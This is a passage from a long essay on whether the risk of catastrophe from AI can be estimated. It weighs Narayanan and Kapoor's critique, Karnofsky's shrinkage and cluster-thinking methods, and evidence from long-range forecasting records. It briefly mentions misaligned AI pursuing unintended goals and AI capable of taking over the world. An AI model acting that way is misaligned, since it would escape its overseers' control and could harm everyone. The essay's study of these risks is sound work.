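which is about 80,000 when ε is 1%. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the forecasters agree on all the others. A tournament made up entirely of such unlikely events would therefore need only about 800. That is a lot of questions, but it's possible to ask them. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the aliens holds up better, since somebody who did well on all 800 might still be hopeless on AI.

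Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. This seems plausible to me, though nobody knows how large the effect is. They also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset, so they say that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of the range. They add in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, whereas the forecaster's "true belief" might be closer to the median.

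The median and the average of someone's risk estimates can be far apart. Somebody who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10% has a median of 0.1% and an average of about 3.4%. The average is the right number for betting on whether the catastrophe happens, so reporting it is not a bias.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they find them less persuasive and think the burden of proof falls on people who want governments to restrict AI. The point about the burden of proof is about what justifies a law, and it doesn't make the estimates any more likely to be too high.

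### What the critics think people can foresee

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and added a definition. They call a risk speculative if people are unsure whether the true risk is zero, but further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then settled whether it was on course to hit. By contrast, they say, more observation is unlikely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, as a speculative risk like the asteroid.

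I think the asteroid example supports their opponents more than it supports them. Until the new measurements came in, 2% was the right number to use, and it was a good reason to take the measurements. The definition is also hard to reconcile with their essay from the year before, in which they saw little evidence that could change anyone's mind about extinction from AI. If research can settle the matter, even a rough probability helps in deciding how much research to fund. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario AI 2027, also rejects putting speculative risks in a separate, lower-priority category.

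In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's technical capabilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. They give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who described in 2021 what he expected AI to be like by 2026. They found his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but thought he had mostly got the direction of the social effects wrong. They write that the social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if the only change is wider use of existing AI.

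This is nearly the opposite of the claim about dates and designs. If they are right, the toy model's guess about whether somebody builds the technology may be its most reliable, and its guesses about losing control and worldwide damage its least reliable. They also see limits to foresight. They suggest that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

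In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan left out the argument about probabilities in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that people can misuse AI, and discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons. They ask for a stronger justification when a government restricts something before any harm has occurred, partly because the harm may not take the predicted form. They prefer to make society better at withstanding attacks, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. One of their reasons is that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the leading ones, so restrictions gain little time. This is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast that the gap will stay small.

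### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but they accept that nobody can say when it will arrive. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes easy calls from hard ones, using the example of the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1939 he wrote a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. Szilard was right that such a weapon was possible and would matter a great deal, but he could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The letter even suggested that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

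Szilard's example shows that people can sometimes foresee an outcome without knowing the date or the design. But he had the kind of theory that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Physicists had already split uranium atoms, and he had helped show that this released the neutrons a chain reaction needs. We also remember his forecast because it turned out to be right.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar claim on much weaker grounds. According to Fisher and Severini, he declared the technological singularity inevitable in 1983, while saying that the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". Fisher and Severini think the most confident arguments of this kind rest on something closer to faith in technology than to science. When Yudkowsky and Soares say we know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous, they treat a point their critics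 dispute as an easy call. They would need to show that their reasons are more like Szilard's than Vinge's.

### From "unpredictable" to "unlikely"

In October 1903 the New York Times suggested that it might take mathematicians and engineers between one million and ten million years to build a machine that could fly. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. The newspaper could safely have said that nobody knew how long it would take, but it wrongly assumed that because the problem looked hard, the solution must be far off.

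A similar mistake is to go from "nobody can estimate this risk" to "this risk is close to zero". A reader made this point in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, asking how, if forecasts about AI are so unreliable, the two could be confident that restricting its development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but also wanted them to do some good if the risk is high. Toby Ord holds a similar view about dates, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Ord's median estimate for an AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, though he can't rule out its arriving within nine months, and he warns that broad uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the most convenient date.

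Giving a catastrophe a probability of one in a million is a confident forecast, because it means being 99.9999% sure that the catastrophe won't happen. That confidence requires a great deal of knowledge about the technology, which nobody can have if the technology is too unpredictable to forecast.

Some critics say that an estimate should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct. This argument uses past years as a reference class for future ones, so anyone who also argues that AI has no reference class can't consistently make it.

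Another argument is that any particular story about an unpredictable future is improbable. If there are a hundred equally likely outcomes, each has only a 1% chance. But "catastrophe" covers many stories. Its probability is 30% if thirty of the hundred outcomes are disasters, and 1% if only one is. We can't infer how many are disasters from the fact that the future is hard to predict.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a better argument for a low risk estimate. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he examines the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He regards this as an extraordinary claim about growth, and argues that its leading defenders have not produced the strong evidence it needs. He doubts it partly because good ideas become harder to find. Fisher and Severini cite economists' findings that research productivity may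 be halving about every thirteen years.

The halving is less damaging than it sounds. If productivity halves every thirteen years, research effort has to double in the same time to keep progress steady, which means growing by about 5.5% a year. Machines that could do research might increase the effort much faster than that, though running experiments and building factories would still take time. Thorstad's objection also applies mainly to a sudden leap in intelligence, which an estimate based on people misusing steadily improving AI does not assume.

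Unlike the unpredictability principle, his argument gives a reason to lower the estimate, and a critic can answer it with evidence about growth. Lower estimates can change people's priorities, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

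### Choosing without a number

People who refuse to estimate the risk still have to decide what to do about it, as The Uncertain Future's builders pointed out. Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice illustrates this. Most of the policies they recommend in *AI as Normal Technology*, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, should help whatever happens with AI. But they also want governments to promote competition cautiously, including through the open release of models, and they admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

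Suppose an open release brings a benefit B if AI remains controllable and does harm H if it doesn't, and the probability that it doesn't is p. The release is worthwhile on average only if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, which means p has to be below B ÷ (B + H). If the harm would be a thousand times as large as the benefit, p has to be below about 0.1%. This condition applies even if p is unknowable.

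The claim that nobody can foresee the effects of acting now is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it is uncertain whether AI policies will help or harm, and by how much, and that limiting who can have powerful AI might make a catastrophe more likely. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell interprets them as saying that preparations made today for distant AI would miss their target, but adds that their argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

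Being unsure whether an action will raise or lower a risk reduces the value of acting, but doesn't always remove it. Suppose the risk is 2%, and a safety measure has a 55% chance of cutting it to 1% and a 45% chance of raising it to 3%. On average the measure lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of what it would achieve if it were certain to work. If the odds were 50–50, the average effect would be zero, even if the risk were 20% and the possible changes ten times as large.

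In that case, a policymaker deciding on the measure could reasonably ignore the risk estimate, because no value of it would change the decision. But somebody has to show this for each measure separately. It may be true of a licensing system for AI companies, which could concentrate power. It is much less likely to be true of research into how AI systems fail, which Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund.

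## The case for giving the models some weight but not taking them literally

People who distrust a model's number can still give it partial weight by moving it towards what they expected beforehand. Karnofsky argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, published in August 2011, two months after his emails with Tallinn. He was writing about donors who multiply several guesses together to estimate how much good a charity does. Such donors may admit that the answer is very rough but act on it anyway, because it seems as likely to be too low as too high.

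Karnofsky points out that nobody should choose a restaurant by average rating alone. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better choice than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for this in its rankings by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. The same rule would give the restaurant with three reviews a score of 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews a score of 4.70.

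There is another reason to distrust estimates that are right on average. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that people who pick the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed. Suppose ten options are all worth nothing, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 1.5 on average. Likewise, someone who compares many possible catastrophes and worries most about the one with the highest estimate has probably picked one whose estimate is too high. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) treats Karnofsky's method as a proposed solution to this problem, though Karnofsky didn't mention the problem directly.

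### How far to move the estimate

Karnofsky starts from a prior, which is what a person expects before seeing the estimate. He assumes that the prior and the estimate's error both follow a bell curve. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the estimate be x, with an error whose standard deviation is e. Amodei, who had been on the call with Tallinn, worked out the result:

adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

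The prior and the estimate each get weight in proportion to the inverse of their variance (the standard deviation squared). If the estimate's error is twice as wide as the prior, the estimate gets a quarter of the prior's weight. Combining the two pulls the estimate towards the prior, which statisticians call shrinkage. In GiveWell's charts, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the initial estimate is 10. The adjusted estimate is 5 if the error is as wide as the prior, but only 0.1 if the error is ten times as wide.

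The method works well when both estimates are based on data. In *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions*, wwiecek combines two estimates of how much a water programme in Kenya reduces deaths. The direct evidence suggests about 8% and the indirect evidence 3.5%. A plain average would be 5.75%, but weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives 4.6%, because the direct estimate is less certain.

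To use the method on a risk estimate, it helps to convert probabilities to log-odds, because a bell curve can run below 0% or above 100%. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 30% has −0.85 and 1% has −4.60. Suppose the outside view gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and a model gives 30%. If the model's error has twice the standard deviation of the prior, the prior gets four-fifths of the weight:

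0.8 × (−4.60) + 0.2 × (−0.85) = −3.85

This converts back to about 2%. If the two standard deviations are equal, the answer is the midpoint of the two log-odds, −2.72, or about 6%.

| Width of the model's error compared with the prior | Weight on the model | Adjusted risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half as wide | 80% | 17% |
| Equally wide | 50% | 6% |
| Twice as wide | 20% | 2% |
| Five times as wide | 4% | 1.2% |

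These figures are medians, and the averages are somewhat higher. If the prior's standard deviation is one unit of log-odds, the 2% median corresponds to an average of about 3%.

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), Karnofsky says he wants to adjust the expected value of an action, because most outside views are about whether an action is a good idea, so he would not treat a probability this way. Someone who can buy Apple shares at half the market price can be confident that this is a good deal without knowing how likely the shares are to reach any particular price. He also rejects treating an uncertain probability as a tiny one. Still, anyone who has to state a risk after seeing both the 1% and the 30% needs some way to combine them, and his formula shows what the answer depends on.

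### The dispute moves to the variances

The prior's width depends on how much the true values vary within the reference class and how sure we are that the new case belongs in it. The error's width depends on how wrong models of this kind usually are. Nobody has a record of the true values or the models' errors for catastrophes from new technology.

Part of the model's error comes from its inputs. If each of the toy model's three guesses is typically off by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 7. That error would be twice as wide as the prior, on a log scale, only if the outside view's 1% were right to within a factor of about 2.6. It is hard to expect that much accuracy from a number that depends on somebody's choice of reference class. Faults in the model's structure widen its error further, perhaps by a lot, but we can't calculate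 by how much.

David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's 2011 post, showed how much an estimate for the typical charity can depend on a guess about how widely charities vary. He took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and supposed that it came from the top 5% of charities. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if charities mostly differ in cost-effectiveness by up to a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they mostly differ by up to a factor of 10. Barry thought the size of this variation was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which was recommending charities partly based on such estimates.

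The same could happen with AI. Someone who thinks warnings about new technology nearly always turn out to be wrong will have a narrow prior, while someone who thinks superhuman AI is unlike anything before it will have a wide one. They could agree on both the 1% and the 30% and still end up at 2% and 17%. Tallinn proposed that he and Karnofsky spend a day comparing the evidence behind their numbers, but this would have helped only if they had also compared how much they trusted each source.

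The prior's centre is also a guess. If the outside view gives 0.1% instead of 1%, the 2% falls to 0.3%. Karnofsky admits that he can't formally justify his prior. He thinks the brain draws on many reference classes, and that a prior built only from the ones he can name would be less accurate than his intuition. He also admits that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want. Amodei said in a comment that he had meant the mathematics to show that explicit estimates mislead, and did not expect people to use it for precise adjustments.

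### One long argument or several short ones

If nobody can fill in the formula, it may be more practical to limit how much any one argument can count. Karnofsky recommends this in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means putting everything into one chain of reasoning, making a best guess at each step and accepting the result, as in a Fermi-style estimate. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans. The more uncertain a perspective is, the less influence it gets, so one that is uncertain enough can't decide the matter however large its numbers are.

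Karnofsky imagines a donor choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one that researches ways to make space colonization more likely. To be careful, a sequence thinker cuts the space charity's estimate by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for possible incompetence, by 80% because experts prefer vaccines and by 95% because similar charities have a poorer record. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, while two cuts of 50% divide the vaccine charity's estimate by 4. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach when the benefit includes everyone who might ever live on other planets. A cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one point in the space charity's favour, but chooses vaccines because the more reliable perspectives favour them.

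Karnofsky's main argument for cluster thinking is that one wrong or missing step can make the result of a long chain of estimates badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that must hold for cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival) to be worth paying for, and thought each was 50–80% likely. If one should have been 0.001%, or if he missed a condition that unlikely, his overall estimate would be far too high. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems combine several models and limit how much one outlier can change the result. When one part of such a system differs from the others by a factor of ten billion, the likely cause is a programming error.

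For a catastrophe, missing steps can bias the estimate in either direction. The estimate is too high if it omits a necessary condition and too low if it omits a route to disaster, such as the war over the technology in the toy model. Karnofsky expects corrections mostly to bring an estimate back towards normality, which is more plausible for a charity's promised benefits than for a list of things that could go wrong.

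He still wants people to use explicit models. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and lets other people see and criticise the assumptions. He would use it to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes a similar plan to keep the best-guess models and spend more time on perspectives outside them, instead of making the models more elaborate.

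Muehlhauser proposed something close to cluster thinking in *Model Combination and Adjustment* to end what he calls "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own set of past cases. He would combine many outside views, weighted by relevance, and then adjust the result if there is good inside knowledge. For example, a visitor to San Francisco might choose a Thai restaurant by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. But if the visitor has just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, that should override all three.

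### Is the answer somewhere in the middle?

In comments on GiveWell's 2014 post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt asked whether it makes sense to blend models that contradict each other. Cotton-Barratt argued that if two models give very different answers with high confidence, the truth probably isn't in between, and one of them is badly wrong. Beckstead suggested averaging the models' answers, weighted by the probability that each model is correct.

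For a risk estimate, this makes a big difference. The forecaster Nuño Sempere does something similar to Beckstead. Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, suggests asking what probability a model gives, whether the model is roughly correct, and how likely the catastrophe is if it isn't. With a 20% chance that the 30% model is right, and a 1% risk otherwise, the answer is

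0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%

Shrinkage with the same 20% weight gave only 2%. With shrinkage, the outside view and the model are two noisy measurements of the same thing, whereas in Sempere's method they are competing alternatives. His method seems better when the doubt is whether the model's basic concepts apply at all, which was Amodei's worry in 2011. Shrinkage suits doubt about the sizes of the inputs. Sempere's own estimate of the risk from AI is around 10%.

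Karnofsky replied to Beckstead that his perspectives aren't rivals, since a calculation and a track record can both be informative. Some evidence supports combining models this way. A 2011 paper on machine learning, which readers discussed under *Model Combination and Adjustment*, found that the standard method of averaging models does worse than simpler methods because it assumes that exactly one model is right. Allowing for combinations of models solved the problem. But those researchers had data to test their combinations on, and nobody has such data for extinction.

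### "No clue" about the stars

In early 2014, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued by email about where a donor who cares about the far future should give. Karnofsky said he had "no clue" how likely people were to colonize the stars. He wasn't confident enough to put the chance that the far future matters overwhelmingly as low as one in ten billion, but he didn't accept that the chance must therefore be high enough to settle where to give. He was unhappy endorsing either a small or a large figure. Some philosophers would express this position with an imprecise probability, which is a range instead of a single number. But he did understand something about helping people in Africa, and he thought someone in his position should give there.

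Yudkowsky found it wildly unreasonable to expect that the charity with the best evidence of saving lives today would also happen to be the best one for the far future. Karnofsky replied that he expected the best opportunity to look more like Yudkowsky's institute than like the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. But he didn't know which opportunity it was, and he thought funding bednets was better than guessing at random. Similarly, if a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week doing whatever would help Africa most, Karnofsky would probably tell him to spend it working as a dentist.

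Yudkowsky warned against what he called "epistemic despair", using himself as an example. In 2009 he had suspected that economists understood too little for the American government's stimulus plan to do any good. By 2014 he thought that if policymakers had dropped their plans because of such doubts, they would have caused another Great Depression. Karnofsky replied that the Federal Reserve was in the best position to know what to do and should do it, but that if the Yudkowsky of 2009 had been given control of the Fed, he should have given it back immediately.

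This is sensible advice for a donor with two hours a year to choose a charity, because the donor can choose something they understand better. It is less useful to a government deciding whether to regulate AI, because the government can't leave that decision to somebody better placed. Karnofsky similarly limited his own advice to that year's donation, and said that he could and should be learning more about AI.

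In a conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky on 16 January, Karnofsky doubted that anyone could rank the dangers finely, because there was too much guesswork to separate risks that could kill everyone from other disasters on an unprecedented scale. Yudkowsky pointed out that a 90% chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects is ninety times as bad as a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic but did not think anyone knew the probabilities well enough to use it.

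### Fat tails

Toby Ord accepted the principle of shrinkage when Karnofsky first proposed it. In a comment on GiveWell's 2011 post, he said that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on another. But he thought a bell curve was the wrong shape for the prior in some problems. The shape matters because a surprising estimate shifts a prior with fatter tails much more.

A Cauchy distribution looks rather like a bell curve in the middle but puts far more probability in the tails. The table uses Karnofsky's example, with a prior centred on 0 and an estimate of 10, and compares his bell-curve prior with a Cauchy prior whose middle half covers the same range.

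| Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Adjusted estimate, bell-curve prior | Adjusted estimate, Cauchy prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the prior is a bell curve, a true value of 10 is practically impossible, so the estimate is more likely to be far off. The Cauchy prior puts about 2% of true values above 10, so the estimate could easily be right.

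Karnofsky replied in 2014 that his argument doesn't need thin tails, because a very rough estimate should have little effect whatever the shape of the prior. The bottom row supports this, but the middle row doesn't, because an estimate with an error of 3 is still rough, and whether to ignore most of it or accept most of it depends on the choice of prior.

Karnofsky's own worked example, which used very fat tails, had another problem. Cotton-Barratt noticed that it gave medians but called them expectations, and Karnofsky added a note saying so. For the most optimistic of the three models, the median was 22,545 but the mean was about 156 billion. Combining the three models brought the mean down to 5,289, so the estimate still shrank greatly.

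### When discounting becomes an excuse

A cluster thinker who has lost an argument can always say that other perspectives matter more. Helen Toner commented on GiveWell's 2014 post that this looks very like rationalisation, where someone whose argument has failed brings up a new one. Beckstead was at least as worried about doing it himself. If he had ten reasons for a view, hardly anyone would bother to refute more than a few, so he could always fall back on the rest. Karnofsky conceded that he often mistakes rationalisation for honest weighing, and the other way round.

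Robert Wiblin made a related objection about scale. Suppose a donor believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system and gives the space charity the maximum score for possible impact. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The charity's score cannot rise, so the donor's decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails in the cases that matter most. An unprecedented catastrophe is such a case, because it is hard to model and overlooking it could do great harm.

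Karnofsky answered that an argument's influence should have a limit, which should rise as the argument becomes more certain. A moderately certain argument can therefore matter a lot if it is about something very important. This meets Wiblin's objection only if people investigate the strange arguments and raise the limit when those arguments hold up.

### How Karnofsky's view of AI changed

Karnofsky did investigate, and came to give the danger from AI much more weight. He wrote in the June 2014 GiveWell post that he had at first resisted several ideas he now considered extremely important, including other people's views about the worst global risks. He had taken these ideas for naive chains of logic and underestimated how much work had gone into them.

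In his later account, which Open Philanthropy published, he attributes most of the change to what he learned about the experts. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and came to think that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the danger, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. A conference on the subject in early 2015 strengthened this impression. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so the lack of endorsements meant much less than he had thought.

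He also lost confidence in his argument that AI would be a tool like Google Maps, whose workings people could inspect. Progress in deep learning (large neural networks learning from data) and reinforcement learning (programs learning by trial and error) made it seem more likely that agents would be easier to build than tools and that their workings would be hard to understand. During 2015 he also changed his mind about how soon to expect AI that would transform society, and in 2016 he argued that reducing its risks was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

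In terms of the formula, Karnofsky had mostly been too sure of his prior. If someone in the earlier example decides they were also too sure of their 1% prior and makes it four times as wide, their estimate will rise from 2% to 17% without any change to the model. Karnofsky kept his rule of not betting on ideas he hadn't investigated much, but decided to spend more time investigating ones that sounded strange.

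One of his reasons was that critics had not produced compelling counterarguments to the case for AI risk. In 2015, this was only modest evidence that the danger was real. Sempere points out that a small, intelligent community has spent years building the case, and no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against it. People who think the case is nonsense usually move on to something else, so the best objections may not exist yet.

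## What the record of long-range forecasts shows

How far to move an estimate towards a prior depends on how wrong estimates of that kind usually are. Nobody can measure this for catastrophes that have never happened, but many forecasts about technology and politics from past decades can now be checked. Muehlhauser complains in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that most arguments about these forecasts rely on anecdotes. Supporters of long-range forecasting cite a few old forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics cite a few that failed badly, such as a newspaper's guess that flying machines were at least a million years away. A proper test would collect many precise forecasts and wait at least ten years to check them. Hardly anyone has done this, so most of the evidence comes from old forecasts that weren't meant to be scored.

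### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected them from writings going back to the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each to a single date, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range. Experts in AI or related fields made 62 of the predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

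Experts' predictions commonly differed from one another by fifty years, and as a group they looked just like non-experts' predictions. Of the experts' dates, 34% fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, compared with 39% of the non-experts'. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. The theory fit the predictions poorly, since only 12 of the 55 they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

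Armstrong and Sotala conclude that expertise added nothing to forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, and they had good reason to expect this. Experts tend to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Human-level AI had never arrived, so nobody had learned from getting the date wrong. Armstrong and Sotala add that it is much easier to predict how long hard work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It had then been open for about 150 years, and few mathematicians would have tried to predict when it would be solved.

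The 95 predicted dates disagree so much that most must be wrong, whenever AI arrives. The comparison with failed predictions is less damaging than it looks, because no human-level AI existed in 2012. Every prediction that had come due by then had to be wrong, which left no successes to compare the rest with. Someone who had predicted AI "in twenty years" once a decade since 1950 would have been wrong every time until the last.

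A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five cases closely. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field, thought a small group could make significant progress in one summer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, later argued that the field's methods would run into trouble. By any reasonable test available at the time, the Dartmouth group should have been much more reliable, but Dreyfus turned out to be right. This makes it hard to rely on credentials when choosing whom to trust. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that predictions from explicit models do better than judgement alone, which favours Fermi-style estimates, but five case studies are too few to establish this.

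### Scoring the futurists

The most famous attempt to forecast technology in general is probably *The Year 2000*, which the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published in 1967. It listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay". About 45% passed, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016). Business use of computers and satellite television were among the best forecasts, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

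Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on the list. If they meant that they expected that many to come true, they were very overconfident. Muehlhauser reads it that way because they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations with odds as high as five to one, or 83%, so everything on the first list should have been more likely than that. But some of the forecasts were so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had happened, and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were.

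A list like this also leaves out one kind of mistake, the failure to foresee an invention. Kahn and Wiener wrote down innovations they expected, so every miss on the list is something that failed to arrive.

Two later reviews of futurists reached opposite verdicts. The engineer Dan Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Of the predictions Luu could score, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Karnofsky, in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, considered forecasts by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, most of which looked 30 to 50 years ahead or more. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions had not been obvious. Karnofsky thinks it is unfair to compare today's AI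 forecasts with these older ones, because people have put much more work into the AI forecasts and have argued over them.

The scores depend heavily on who does the scoring. A widely repeated figure for Kurzweil's accuracy is 86%, which counts 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as only a year or two off. Luu checked the same list and arrived at 7%. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and found his record surprisingly good but his own assessment of it very inaccurate.

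In one of his failed forecasts, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. The real increase was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which couldn't continue forever. Luu found that most of the futurists, like Kurzweil, applied one big idea to everything, knew little about each subject and didn't study their past mistakes.

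Luu says the people with better records knew their subjects deeply, but he picked them from memory because he already thought they had done well. He also scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, but Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions, which makes it easier to be right without working out what will happen.

The percentage of forecasts that came true therefore means little unless we know how difficult they were and how confident the forecaster was. Karnofsky calls a score of about half "fine", and Muehlhauser treats 45% as a serious failure. Both can be right, because Kahn and Wiener expressed far more confidence than their accuracy justified. If they had given each of their hundred innovations a 45% chance, they would have been well calibrated without knowing anything more about technology. This modestly favours using probabilities, since a forecaster can correct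 overconfidence without getting better at foreseeing the future.

### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

The best test of long-range probability forecasts comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists for the probability that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares the forecasts with what happened.

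Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to borders. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock says the surprise was how well the specialists distinguished countries that would get nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't, even 25 years ahead. Accuracy fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with.

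Tetlock and colleagues chose questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, and researchers know something about why they change. Tetlock and colleagues compare this kind of forecasting to the work of an engineer who can't predict when a house will slide down a hill but can say that a steep slope and shallow foundations make a slide more likely. They also admit that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had to hurry.

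There were even fewer events than forecasters. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers and tested a weapon in those decades, so the specialists' success depended on how they rated a few countries, however many specialists took part. Their advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also got the bomb, but disappeared when the forecasts were rescored as if there had instead been a nuclear war. So the specialists looked skilful partly because the kind of event they took least seriously didn't happen, and an unprecedented catastrophe may well be of that kind.

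Two mistakes can also cancel out. If a country has a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. People often raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer, so a forecaster might say 50% for five years and 60% for 25. If the true 25-year figure is 60%, the forecaster got it right by starting with a five-year estimate that was too high and then raising it too little.

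### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised was meant to connect skill at short-range forecasting with estimates of catastrophe. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who had done unusually well on short-range questions, mostly about world politics. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

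*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how the forecasting exercise worked. Participants first gave their own forecasts, then discussed them in groups, with superforecasters and experts kept apart, and could change their answers. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. Finally, they showed everybody the other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

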